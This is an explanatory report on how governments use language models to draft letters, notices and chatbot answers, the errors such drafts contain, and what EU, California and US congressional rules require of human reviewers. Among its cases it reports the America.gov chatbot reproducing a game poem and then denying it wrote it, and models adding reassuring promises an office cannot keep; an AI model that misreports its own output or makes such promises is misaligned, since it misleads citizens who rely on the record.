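# Human oversight of AI-drafted government communication: what review requires and how recipients judge the result

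## What is AI-drafted government communication, and what is human oversight meant to secure?

AI-drafted government communication is text that a public body sends, publishes or enacts after generative AI has written the first draft. Generative AI is software that produces new text in response to an instruction. In government offices it is almost always a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Officials use it for replies to citizens, notices, reports and bills. Most rules on the practice rely on one safeguard, human oversight, which means that a staff member (the reviewer) checks the draft before anyone outside the office sees it.

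### From letter to reply

Suppose a mother in England emails the Department for Education because a school where her son's sister is already a pupil has turned him down. She asks whether she can still appeal and by what date. Offices handle such emails differently, but UK departments have published enough about their tools to show a typical process.

AI can sort correspondence before anyone drafts a reply. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) uses a tool called *Correspondence Triage* to process every email that reaches its correspondence mailbox, about 30,540 a month. The tool predicts the type of case, the theme and the minister addressed, logs the case, and flags emails that seem to need no answer. Staff can overrule it, and they still write the replies themselves. They have reason to check its output, because the office reports accuracy of about 60% for the component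 that forwards emails or picks a standard response, up from about 34% for the previous model.

An official instructs the Department for Education's *Correspondence Drafter*, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, by pasting the body of the email into a text box, and can adjust the tone and intended audience. The tool searches the department's briefing packs, which hold its standard lines on subjects such as school admissions, and the model writes a complete email from what the search finds. The official reads the draft, edits or rewrites it, copies it into a new message, checks the content and address once more, and sends it.

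The department expects the tool to cut drafting time from about 30 minutes to one minute and to deal with 800 of the roughly 1,000 queries that arrive each month. These are forecasts for a pilot that drafting teams had not yet tested. Under the old process, the official spent that half hour looking through the briefing pack, so reading the source was part of writing the letter. With the tool, reading the source is a separate task that the official has to choose to do, and the department gives no estimate of how long it should take.

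The Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes crime in England and Wales, divides the work among more people. Its *Correspondence Drafting Tool* selects a template and fills it from the case file, an author refines the text, and then a reviewer and an approver look at it in turn. The service lists fabrication (a statement, source or rule that the model invented, often called a hallucination) among the main risks, and relies mostly on these people to catch it.

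Who signs the reply depends on how the letter arrived. Under the Cabinet Office's *Guide to Handling Correspondence* (2021), an official answers a member of the public who writes in directly. If the mother goes through her MP, a minister normally signs the reply.

AI drafting is entering a correspondence system that already relies on standard text rather than carefully composed personal letters. Departments received 181,927 pieces of correspondence from MPs and peers in 2025, 31% more than in 2024, and answered 71% of them within 20 working days, according to the Cabinet Office's *Data on responses to correspondence from MPs and Peers in 2025* (2026). In *The correspondence system is adrift from its purpose*, Watts (2026), a former civil servant who drafted about 100 such replies, describes texts assembled from pre-authorised lines, and correspondents who wrote back several times because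 nobody had answered their question. In a longer version of the argument, Public Digital's *Why the UK Government correspondence system fails citizens* (2026), Watts attributes the reliance on these lines to junior staff feeling safe with the script, because nobody gets into trouble for a sentence that is already in it. This is one person's experience, mostly of policy letters, but a model that drafts from the same lines can be expected to produce replies faster and miss the same questions.

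### Why a fluent draft may be wrong

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It is trained to do this by adjusting its internal numbers as it processes an enormous quantity of text, and further training pushes it towards answers that people rate as helpful. When it drafts a reply, it uses the text it has been given (the instruction, the mother's email, any passages from the briefing pack) to compute a probability for each possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Nothing in this process requires a statement to be true. "You have until 12 May" and "you have until 2 June" are equally good English, and the model can produce the wrong date as easily as the right one.

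A model writes fluently because it has seen the general patterns of the language many times, but accuracy depends on one particular fact, which may be rare, out of date, or true only in this mother's local area. In human writers, fluency and accuracy usually go together, since someone who can write a clear letter about admission appeals probably knows something about them. Reviewers have spent their working lives relying on fluency as a sign of accuracy, but in an AI draft it is very weak evidence.

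The education department's design narrows the gap through retrieval-augmented generation. The software converts passages from the briefing packs into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, does the same to the incoming email, and gives the model the passages whose numbers are closest to the email's. If a question falls outside the packs, the tool should reply that the information is not available. This gives the model something true to work from, but it doesn't guarantee that the closest passage contains the answer or is current. The department's list of documents includes a brief on period products from October 2022 and one on pupil behaviour from June 2025, and a reply based on an old brief reads as smoothly as one based on a new brief.

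### Four kinds of text

A reply to one person is only one kind of text a public body might draft with AI. What oversight can do depends on who reads the text and whether any human sees it before it reaches those readers.

| Kind of text | Who reads it | Who sees it before release |
|---|---|---|
| Individual reply | The person who wrote in | An official, sometimes several |
| Published document (report, notice, guidance) | Anyone | Officials and editors |
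| Legal text (bill, regulation) | Legislators, courts and the people it binds | Drafters, lawyers and, for a bill, the legislature |
| Live chatbot answer | The person who asked | Nobody |

Readers are the last check on errors, but they can't always catch them. A wrong figure in a published report may reach thousands of people, some of whom know the correct one. A wrong deadline in a letter reaches one person, who wrote in because she didn't know the deadline. An error in a statute can bind people who have never read it.

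Chatbots are the exception because no one reviews their answers before citizens see them. Staff can test the system beforehand, restrict its sources and read the logs afterwards, but they can't stop a particular bad answer. Americans are wary of chatbots, at least in politics. Neblo (2025), in *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, told Congress that only 21% of 1,001 US adults thought an AI chatbot on a member's website would be an effective way to engage. Of the eight methods in the survey, it was the only one that most people did not expect to use.

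### What the check is for

A human reviewer has to make sure, at a minimum, that a draft is accurate, answers all the points, and shows contact details. A draft can pass on any of these while failing the others. HMRC, the UK tax authority, has a question for each in the checklist for replies to complaints in its staff manual, *Complaint Handling Guidance*.

Accuracy means that the statements of fact and law are true and up to date, which the reviewer needs the source to check. Fit means that the reply deals with this person's question and circumstances, so the reviewer also needs the incoming letter. Fit is part of the Cabinet Office's definition of a "substantive reply", which is one that answers all or most of the points raised. The last aim is that a named person or office answers for the text, so that the recipient can go back to someone with the authority to correct a mistake.

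For the mother in the earlier example, a correct summary of national admissions policy would be accurate but useless. A reply about her son's case could still lose her the appeal if it gave the wrong date. Even an accurate, relevant reply would leave her unable to write back when the school disputed it, if it came from an address that accepts no answers.

The danger for any office that uses AI drafts is that a signature can secure the last aim, answerability, without anyone checking the draft. A minister who signs a letter is answerable for it in Parliament whether or not anyone compared it with the briefing pack. Ministers signed letters they hadn't written long before language models existed, and this works tolerably when a more junior official has made that comparison. Two kinds of review therefore need separate names. In substantive review, the reviewer compares the draft with the case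 and the sources, and has the time and authority to change or reject it. Nominal review is approval without a check that could have found the errors, though on paper it can look identical to substantive review.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that who answers for a system's output matters even when the output is correct. People ask by what right a system governs them as well as whether it performs, and they experience even correct outputs as arbitrary without reasons they can follow, a visible author and a real second look. Abiri is writing about systems that rank, filter and decide. A drafting tool does less than that, so the argument applies only in part, and it applies best where a letter works like a decision. A mother who learns by email that her deadline has passed will probably not care whether the office classes the email as a decision or as correspondence.

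### Legitimacy, trust and satisfaction

Departments also hope that good letters will improve people's view of government, and this hope runs several ideas together.

Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a public body acts rightfully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces this descriptive sense to the sociologist Max Weber and contrasts it with a normative sense, in which an institution is legitimate only if its power meets some standard of justification, whatever the public thinks. Some theorists don't separate the two senses so sharply. David Beetham, for example, held that power is legitimate when people's own beliefs would justify it, which is a stricter test than whether they believe in it. On Beetham's view, a department gains no legitimacy from a letter that wins a citizen over by misstating the law, because her own standards would condemn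 the letter if she found out.

Trust is a narrower concept, which Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009) describe in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs* as a judgement that leaders mean well, the administration is competent and government delivers. They treat trustworthiness and fair procedure as the two sources of legitimacy, which they define as a sense of obligation or willingness to obey. In interviews with 23,151 people across 18 African countries, they found considerable evidence for both links. They also warn that legitimacy in this sense does not mean that a government will use its power well.

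Satisfaction is narrower still, because it can concern a single outcome or letter. For *What Is Procedural Justice?*, Tyler interviewed 652 citizens about their dealings with police and courts. He treated their satisfaction separately from their evaluation of the authorities and found that fair procedure had a major influence on both. The mother could be unhappy with the answer but still trust the department's competence and accept its right to set the rules. She could also be delighted by a warm letter that is false. Neblo makes a related point about Congress, that an office may give citizens excellent customer service without treating them as the partners in self-government they want to be.

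Political scientists also sort legitimacy by where in the process it arises. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input from output legitimacy, and Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy for what happens in between. All three terms come from systems theory. Scharpf and Schmidt applied them to the European Union, but each has a clear counterpart in the handling of government correspondence.

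- Input legitimacy depends on whether citizens' demands get into the system. If 500 parents write about admissions, it matters whether the policy team ever learns of it or each parent just gets a standard text back.
- Throughput legitimacy depends on how the institution works inside, including its openness and accountability. Here the test is whether the mother can find out who handled her letter and who is responsible for the reply.
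- Output legitimacy depends on whether the result works for people. The mother learns the right date and lodges her appeal in time.

Researchers can measure these separately, and AI may affect them differently. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020) reports an early experiment that compared EU budget decisions made by politicians, by an automated system, and by both together. Perceived input legitimacy fell by 0.49 on the study's scale when the system decided alone, and by about half as much, 0.26, when politicians shared the decision. However, the experiment tested who makes the decision, and drafting a letter about someone else's decision is a much smaller role for AI.

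Procedural justice is close to throughput, but it is the recipient's own judgement of whether the process was fair. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, divide it into the fairness of decision making (voice and neutrality) and the fairness of treatment (trust and respect). Suppose two letters both tell the mother she has missed the deadline. One quotes the rule. The other responds to what she wrote about her daughter, explains that the same date applies to every parent, and gives a name and a phone number. The theory predicts that she will accept the second more readily, though much of the evidence for it comes from police and courts rather than from letters. This raises a problem for AI drafts, because a model can easily write that the department has considered her concerns, whether or not anyone has.

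### How common the practice is

Drafting tools with a documented chain of review are still mostly pilots. The Crown Prosecution Service's tool had 30 users when the agency described it in August 2025. The Wire Report's *Canadian Heritage explores using AI to draft ministerial correspondence* (2025) covers an experiment at a Canadian department. New Zealand's business ministry, MBIE, has tested Microsoft's Copilot for drafting ministerial replies.

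Individual officials have moved much faster. The broadest evidence comes from *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries: 999 in the UK, 950 in the United States, 845 in South Africa and 568 across seven EU states. Respondents came through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and answered in English. The researchers did not weight the results to match the public sector workforce. A third of the sample worked in education and 64% were under 40, so the percentages describe a young and probably tech-friendly group. The fieldwork dates from March 2025, and use may have grown in the more than a year and a half since.

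| Region | Use generative AI at work | Say their organisation has adopted AI |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 84% | just over 50% |
| United States | 70% | 32% |
| European Union | 65% | 19% |
| United Kingdom | 55% | 36% |

The gap is widest in Europe, and if anything the table understates it, because the second column covers adoption of any AI while the first covers only generative AI. In the UK, the share of users had risen from 22% in the team's 2023 survey. More than 70% of users reported writing emails, the most common task, while working directly with the public was among the least common. The survey does not show how many of those emails went to citizens and how many to colleagues.

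Guidance has not kept pace. The UK government published its Generative AI Framework in January 2024, and 14 months later 8% of UK respondents had heard of it. The true figure may be lower, since 9% of the Americans in the sample also claimed to know the framework, though few of them probably had much reason to. Esnaashari and colleagues caution that people tend to overstate such knowledge. More than half of all respondents thought there was too little guidance, and frontline workers knew less about existing guidance than their colleagues did.

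This matters more for oversight than the overall rate of use. An official who drafts a reply in a personal ChatGPT account is both author and reviewer, works without an approved briefing pack, and may not mention using the model. The colleague who approves the letter will then check it as they would any colleague's work.

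## What goes wrong in AI-drafted official text, and how does it reach citizens?

Officials who check a colleague's letter know roughly what to look for, such as a misspelt name, a date copied from the wrong line, or a paragraph left over from an old template. A language model can make these mistakes too, but it also makes some that a competent colleague hardly ever would, like citing a regulation that does not exist. Most of the public scandals involve invented sources. Other errors are harder to see and probably do more harm to the recipient.

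### Seven errors in one letter

Mr Hale, an invented claimant, receives housing support under an invented scheme. He writes that a shop has offered him 12 hours' work a week and that his adult daughter has moved out, and he asks whether his payments will change. He must report new earnings within 14 days and his daughter's move on a separate form, and he has 30 days to appeal against any new decision. An AI draft of the reply could go wrong in at least seven ways.

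| Error | In the letter to Mr Hale | What a reviewer needs to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | "Regulation 41B protects your payments for three months." There is no Regulation 41B. | The regulations |
| Real source that does not support the claim | The draft cites a leaflet for a rule that ignores the first £200 of earnings. The leaflet exists, but it covers only savings. | The leaflet, and time to read it |
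| Misstated rule or deadline | "Please report your earnings within 30 days." | The current rule |
| Promise the office cannot keep | "We will hold your payments steady until you have settled in." | Knowledge of what the office may do |
| Facts from the wrong case | "As you live with your partner..." Mr Hale lives alone. | The case file |
| Omission | A correct answer about the job, and nothing about the form for his daughter's move. | His letter and the rules on household changes |
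| Irrelevant reply | Three clear paragraphs on how to apply for housing support. | His letter |

A model can invent sources because citations have a regular form, and after processing millions of them it can produce another whether or not the work exists. The misused leaflet is a similar error, in which the model picks a real document on roughly the right subject but nothing in the process makes it check the claim against the contents. Models get deadlines wrong when several numbers could fit, such as the 14 days and 30 days in Mr Hale's scheme.

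AI drafts make promises because the models are trained to give helpful answers, and people find reassurance helpful. A reviewer who compares each statement with its source will miss a promise, because it has no source. The promise also isn't false when the office sends it, since a promise that payments will stay the same, for example, becomes false only when they drop.

When a letter contains facts from the wrong case, they often come from material that staff or software gave the model, such as an old email thread or a similar claimant's record. If those details belong to a real person, the letter also breaches their privacy. If a search finds the passage on earnings but misses the one on household changes, the model will write a fluent answer to only half of Mr Hale's letter, and nothing in the draft will alert a reviewer to the missing half.

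Mr Hale knows that he has no partner and can see that nobody has answered his question. But like the mother with the school appeal, he can't spot a wrong deadline or a promise that the office has no power to keep. Both are consequential errors, meaning errors that could lead a recipient to act wrongly, lose an entitlement or be misled about a public matter. A journalist or an opposing lawyer can look up a citation in minutes but will never see Mr Hale's file. This largely explains why the public record consists mostly of false citations.

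### Hennepin County v. HHS

The fullest judicial account of such citations in a government document comes from a dispute over sex education, in which Judge Christopher Cooper issued a preliminary ruling on 19 August 2026 (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2026).

Congress set aside $101 million in 2026 for the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program. By law, three quarters of the grant money goes to repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation has proved effective, and the rest to testing new ones. On 23 June the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published two notices inviting applications, one for each type of grant. Both required applicants to teach "body literacy", which HHS's Office of Population Affairs defines as understanding how the healthy body works. At the end of the month HHS cancelled 53 of its 67 existing grants without warning, according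 to the South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (2026). Hennepin County in Minnesota, King County in Washington state and two non-profits sued in July.

HHS had a particular need for evidence because another judge had struck down an earlier version of the policy in October 2025, partly for lack of a reasoned justification. The new notices had footnotes, and Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) emphasizes that the false ones appear exactly where the law required proof. Nobody has shown who wrote these footnotes, or how. An official could have asked a model for studies supporting a claim, and the model could have supplied them even though none existed.

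Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, looked up the seven articles that HHS cited. Two appeared to be invented. Three more had not appeared in the journals named, though their titles resembled those of articles in other journals. One convincing example, in the notice from the Office of Population Affairs, cites "Sex Partner Concurrency: Measurement, Prevalence, and Correlates Among Adolescents", by Manhart and three co-authors, with a volume, an issue and page numbers from the *American Journal of Public Health* for 2011. Manhart and the same co-authors did publish an article on this subject, but it appeared in *Sexually Transmitted Diseases* in 2002, and its title ends with "urban 18-39-year-olds" rather than "Adolescents", the group HHS needed evidence about.

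A reviewer who noticed the wrong journal and corrected the footnote would still have left a real source attached to a claim it doesn't support. Two of the errors from Mr Hale's letter occur together here. In the plaintiffs' brief, published by Public Citizen (2026), the lawyers point out that the real article is about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners and has no bearing on how adolescents make decisions. HHS cited another article that it had attributed to the wrong journal, a review of how well certain family planning methods work, for the claim that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent.

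The judge wrote that the notices "(remarkably)" referred to studies that appeared either not to exist or not to support the claims, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". The judge inferred this from the pattern of errors, and the inference was a good one. People who cite from memory get a year or a page number wrong, but they seldom change the population in a title to suit the argument and then add a full set of plausible page numbers. Still, the ruling does not establish that HHS staff used a model, which model it was, or whether anyone reviewed the notices. Someone might have copied the references from an outside group's document, in which case the AI was used elsewhere and HHS failed only to check the references. *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (Vohnoutka, 2026) reported that HHS did not answer *The Washington Post*'s request for comment.

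The evidence for the count of five out of seven is also weaker than the coverage suggested. The count comes from Talmor's sworn declaration, which the judge quoted. The government had not rebutted it, and its lawyers argued that an emergency hearing left no room to discuss the merits fully. Vohnoutka attributes the count to the judge. Crosscheck calls all five citations "not real", though three of them resemble real articles, and misattributes to the D.C. Circuit a sentence that the judge had quoted from the Ninth Circuit.

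The finding mattered because the Administrative Procedure Act lets judges set aside a federal agency's action if it is "arbitrary and capricious". An agency has wide freedom to choose a policy, but it must weigh the evidence and explain its choice. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that HHS had probably failed in several ways. Its terms were too vague to follow, several of its demands went against the evidence, and it had changed course without acknowledging the change. The false citations take up a few lines of the 61-page opinion, alongside HHS's admission that the country has almost no standards for body literacy education and expert testimony that no suitable curriculum existed. The plaintiffs would probably have won even without the false citations. The judge did not rule that drafting with AI is unlawful, or that a false citation is enough to invalidate a policy.

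Because of the citations, HHS lost most of the research it had offered for its new requirement. Courts judge an agency on the reasons it gave at the time, so HHS probably could not have saved these notices by finding better studies afterwards. The judge applied the same rule to the government's lawyers, who tried at the hearing to soften what the notices required.

*Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) bars HHS from carrying out the new policy until the case ends. The judge did not restore the cancelled grants, because it was unclear whether that claim belonged in a different court. The dispute has since shifted to who gets the money. In October, Hennepin County alleged that the administration had illegally awarded programme funds to a contractor with links to President Trump, out of public view and with unusual haste (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Minn. county alleges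 federal administration illegally awarded teen pregnancy prevention funds*).

If the notices had stood, counties and charities would have built courses around body literacy to qualify for the money, and the notices' contents would have reached teenagers through those courses. Hardly any of the teenagers or their parents would have seen the original footnotes.

### Other invented sources, and the checks that were missing

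Thirteen months before HHS published the grant notices, a commission led by its secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had similar trouble. Its "MAHA Report" on children's health, published in May 2025, had 522 footnotes. *The Washington Post* found that at least 21 links led to dead pages and that several of the cited studies did not exist, as Vohnoutka recounts. Some references also carried a marker that OpenAI's software attaches to citations, which is more direct evidence of AI use than anything in the Hennepin ruling. Nobody opened every link before release, which is about the simplest check there is.

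*Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases from around the world in which fabricated references slipped into official or quasi-official documents. One was the South African government's draft policy on AI. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it in April 2026 after journalists found invented articles in its reference list. He said the most likely explanation was that AI-generated citations had been included without proper verification. Outsiders caught the problem before the policy took effect because the government had published the draft for comment, a step that a letter to an individual such as Mr Hale does not go through.

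In Australia the false references came from a contractor. The employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. After the department published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used GPT-4o, and repaid part of the fee. Neither Deloitte's checks before delivery nor the department's before publication caught these errors. An office that buys a report from a large firm may well assume that the fee covers checking.

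None of these checks required much expertise. A junior official with a library login can check whether a cited article exists. AI-drafted bills are harder to check, because a clause can be wrong without citing anything.

### Chatbots, where nobody reads the answer first

In each of these cases somebody had the chance to stop the text, but a chatbot's answers go straight to the public, including any errors.

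New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners with the city's rules. In March 2024, reporters at The Markup, a news site that covers technology, asked it ordinary questions. According to the bot, landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, and shops could refuse cash. All three are illegal in the city. Ten of the site's staff separately asked the voucher question, and all got the same wrong answer.

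These were misstated rules, the kind of error that a person asking for guidance is least able to spot. A bot that consistently gives the same wrong answer also misleads nearly everyone who asks, whereas an official who misremembers the rule on vouchers misleads only the people they deal with. But a consistent error is easy to find by testing, and one housing lawyer with a list of 50 common questions could have found this one before launch.

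The city kept the bot online and strengthened its warnings that answers might be wrong. Such warnings leave citizens to check the answers themselves, by finding and reading the rules that the bot was supposed to save them from looking up. In January 2026, almost two years after the reporters published their findings, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he would shut the bot down to save money.

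Governments continue to launch chatbots. *The US government's new AI chatbot gives Minecraft's end poem* (Dent, 2026) describes how the federal America.gov bot wrote a reworked version of a poem from a video game and then denied writing it. The poem is harmless, but a similar denial would be more harmful in a dispute over benefits, where a citizen who acted on bad advice needs a reliable record of what the bot told them.

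Stories like these can't show how often a chatbot is wrong. Measuring that requires fixing a set of questions in advance and having qualified people mark every answer. In January 2024, the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration of journalists and researchers, did this for elections. They put voters' questions to five leading models, and election officials and other experts judged about half of the answers inaccurate. The models had no official source to draw on and are all now long out of date, so the figure doesn't indicate how well a bot launched in 2026 would do.

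In the first trial of GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answered questions using the British government's website, nearly 70% of the users who responded found its answers useful. The team nevertheless concluded, in results published in January 2024, that the answers were less accurate than the site required. User ratings can show whether people like a chatbot but are a poor guide to its accuracy, because people can find a clear answer useful without realizing that it gives the wrong deadline.

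A chatbot's accuracy score doesn't measure how much harm its errors do. Suppose a bot answers 100,000 questions a month and gets 97% of them right, which leaves 3,000 wrong answers. Errors about a library's opening hours do little harm, but if many of the errors are about eviction rules, a bot with a lower overall score might well be safer, provided it declines to answer questions about eviction and gives a phone number.

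### Why known cases cannot give an error rate

The figures from the scandals, such as five bad citations out of seven or 21 dead links out of 522 (4%), don't measure how often AI drafts are wrong. Talmor checked the HHS notices because her clients were suing over them, and nobody reports the count for a notice whose footnotes turn out to be sound. Dead links are also a poor measure of invented citations, because the page for a real study may move and an invented study may come with a working link to something else.

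Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many official texts began as AI drafts. Nobody knows that number, since many officials use these tools without their employer's knowledge. It isn't even certain that the notices in the Hennepin case began as AI drafts.

An error normally becomes a public case only if the text is public, an outsider can check the mistake, and somebody has a reason to look. Suppose an office sends 10,000 AI-assisted replies in a year, and 200 of them give the wrong deadline for claiming a payment. Most of those 200 people never connect their lost payment with the letter. A few complain, and the office apologises and corrects the record. The office then has no publicly known cases, just as it would if it had made no mistakes.

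It is also hard to tell how many errors the AI causes, because officials were sending out wrong deadlines and incomplete answers long before they had language models. The natural comparison is the same office's earlier letters, but few offices have measured the errors in those either. A usable estimate would need a random sample of replies from before and after the office started using AI, with each reply checked against the incoming letter, the case file and the rules in force at the time. Checking only the citations would be much quicker, but it would miss five of the seven errors in the letter to Mr Hale.

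## What do laws and official rules require of the human reviewer?

Nobody outside the office will check most letters like Mr Hale's, so someone has to find the errors before the letters go out. Few laws require this check. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed legal definition of a human check, but it covers only text that an office publishes. The rules for letters mostly cover privacy and permission to use AI tools, and much less the accuracy of the letters.

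### Label or check: Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was adopted in 2024 and has been phased in since. Article 50(4), which has applied since 2 August 2026, covers text that an organisation generates or alters with AI and publishes "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". The organisation must disclose the use of AI unless it meets two conditions. Someone must have reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility, meaning they answer for the published text.

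A ministry can therefore satisfy Article 50(4) by publishing an unread AI draft on its website and labelling it as AI-generated, even if half the text is wrong, because the offence is omitting the label. But few press offices will want that label on a minister's announcement, so in practice the article gives them a reason to check the text or to claim that it has been checked.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, devote several pages to what counts as a check. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission wrote them for the national authorities that will enforce the Act.

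The human reviewer must deliberately examine the substance of the text, which includes at least checking the facts. Proofreading, a check by another AI system, and quick approval by an editor who hasn't engaged with the content don't count as review. Merely having an editorial policy isn't enough either. Bodies with an editor in charge can instead rely on editorial control, but the editor must have the authority to approve, change or reject the text on grounds of substance.

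The Commission's guidelines cover most of what substantive review involves, but they don't require that the reviewer have enough time. A reviewer who has to approve forty pages in a morning may have all the knowledge and authority the guidelines require and still be unable to review the pages properly.

The definition requires reviewers to have "relevant knowledge and professional judgement" on the subject, whatever their rank. A junior caseworker can probably review a page on housing benefit, but a senior press officer who knows nothing about housing law can't. The definition doesn't require a second person, so the official who instructed the model may review the result, although people check text less well when they have just produced it and want to finish.

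The exception also stops applying if someone uses AI to make substantive changes after sign-off. Suppose an expert approves a web page and a web editor then asks a chatbot to cut it by half. If the chatbot drops the sentence about who is excluded from the benefit, the ministry must label the page or have someone review it again. The editor may not realise this, since shortening a text feels like formatting.

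Editorial responsibility is easier to arrange. Someone must hold ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and the public should be able to identify and contact them. The Commission accepts a job title instead of a name and allows it to appear in a website's legal notice.

### What an office has to write down

An office can show that it meets these conditions by signing the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, June 2026). Under Commitment 4 of the part for organisations that use AI, a signatory's internal policy must give the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and describe the procedures and staff devoted to review. Signatories do not have to document individual reviews.

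This makes the rule hard to enforce. Suppose a citizen complains that a ministry published an unreviewed AI text about flood insurance. When the authority asks for evidence, the ministry sends its policy, an organisation chart and the job descriptions of four reviewers. None of these documents shows whether anyone read the page on flood insurance. Under the guidelines, the ministry cannot rely on a policy alone, but the code does not require it to keep the one record that would show whether someone reviewed the text.

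The gap is defensible because the same rules apply to private publishers, and letting regulators demand a log of every editorial reading would raise concerns about press freedom. Bontcheva and colleagues let media companies rely on their existing editorial procedures, and add that the commitment must not affect editorial independence or the protection of journalists' sources. Ministries need such protection much less. Many already record who approved a document, and adding a line on what the reviewer checked it against would take little work.

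The European Commission also gives a rather lenient example, in which AI-generated public safety warnings need no label if a public official approves them first and the responsible agency answers for them. The example does not specify what the official checked. The sensible reading is that the official must have verified the warning, because the ban on cursory approval would mean very little if approval alone were enough. However, an agency in a hurry might treat approval alone as sufficient.

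Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national authority. Companies face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. EU institutions face fines of up to €750,000. National ministries may face weaker penalties, because the Act lets each member state decide how far to fine its own public bodies.

### A web page, a press release and a letter

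Suppose the housing ministry of an EU country uses AI to draft three texts about a new rent subsidy.

The web page explains who qualifies for the scheme. Article 50(4) applies because anyone can read the page, it conveys facts, and public services are on the Commission's list of matters of public interest. To avoid the label, the ministry needs to have an official who knows the scheme check the page against the regulations, and to publish a contact for whoever is responsible.

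The press release, which announces the subsidy and quotes the minister, falls under the same rule once the ministry posts it. In many ministries the press office both writes and approves releases. That may not be enough here, because a press officer can judge the tone without knowing whether the income limit is right. The policy team would have to check the figures, and somebody should check the quotation with the minister. If the ministry chooses to label the release, a news site could probably still reprint it without the label. Organisations that only pass on other people's AI text are not responsible for labelling it, though the Commission urges them to keep the marking.

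The letter telling one tenant whether she qualifies falls outside Article 50(4) under both the draft and final guidelines. Text counts as published only if an indeterminate and fairly large number of unrelated people can read it, and the Commission gives "private, interpersonal correspondence (for professional purposes)" as an example of text that is not published. Article 50(4) therefore doesn't require the ministry to label or review an AI draft before sending it to the tenant. It is less clear whether a boilerplate reply to 20,000 tenants counts as published, since every copy has a known addressee but the readers are numerous and unrelated.

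The exclusion makes some sense in a law about informing the public, but it is backwards for the tenant, because her letter is the only one of the three texts that no outsider can correct.

California's *Government Code section 11549.66*, in force since January 2025, applies when a state agency uses generative AI to "directly communicate with a person regarding government services and benefits". A letter or email must open with a prominent disclaimer that AI generated it and include instructions for contacting a human employee, even if a person has reviewed the message.

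| Text | EU, Article 50(4) | California, section 11549.66 |
|---|---|---|
| Web page on the subsidy | Label, unless the ministry reviews the page and someone answers for it | No label |
| Press release | Label, on the same terms | No label |
| Letter to one tenant | No label | Label and a human contact, at least if no person wrote or edited it |

The last cell is worded cautiously because California has not settled whether its law covers an AI draft that an official then edits. A bill to widen the law, the California Legislature's *AB 2412* (2026), illustrates the uncertainty. According to the April analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 2412* (2026), the bill would require disclosure on all public-facing material drafted with the help of generative AI, including press releases and social media posts. The Assembly passed it in May by 73 votes to none. In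 June its author amended it so that the duty would apply only where an agency used AI "instead of a natural person", and expressly not where AI helped with drafting. The author then had the final committee hearing cancelled, and the law's original wording still stands.

The amendment would have exempted most AI-assisted replies from the label, requiring only that a person be involved in some way. An official who pasted an AI draft into an email and sent it could have argued that AI had only assisted. The EU rule, by contrast, requires an office to check the facts to qualify for its exemption.

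### Congress: permission to use the tools

Each US Congress member's office answers its own mail. Each chamber sets rules for its members' offices, and an office may adopt stricter ones. The House adopted its AI policy in September 2024, according to the Committee on House Administration's *CHA, CAO Announce House of Representatives AI Policy* (2024). Five months earlier, the committee had listed human oversight among its "guardrails", explaining that significant decisions "must ultimately rest with human experts". The detailed policies of both chambers are not public. Outsiders know them mainly through reporters who obtained internal documents and through the POPVOX Foundation, a non-profit that helps legislatures use technology and has reviewed the texts.

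According to POPVOX, as reported in The New York Times' *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*, House staff may generally use AI for internal work that involves no sensitive information or major decisions. They need a manager's approval for more demanding uses, such as generating letters to constituents or talking points for the member.

According to POPVOX's summary, the manager must approve the use of AI. That could mean reading each letter, or it could mean giving the mail team permission once to use Copilot and never checking the letters. Only reading the letters counts as review, and it is unclear from the summary which the House intended.

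House staff also may not enter constituents' personal information into a chatbot. A staff member answering a veteran whose disability claim has stalled can ask the model for a general letter about delayed claims, then add the name, dates and circumstances by hand. This protects the veteran's privacy and makes the model less likely to mix up two people's cases. But the model can't respond to the veteran's particular situation, so the staff member must make sure the letter answers his question. The rule may therefore be making irrelevant replies more common, though nobody seems to have measured this.

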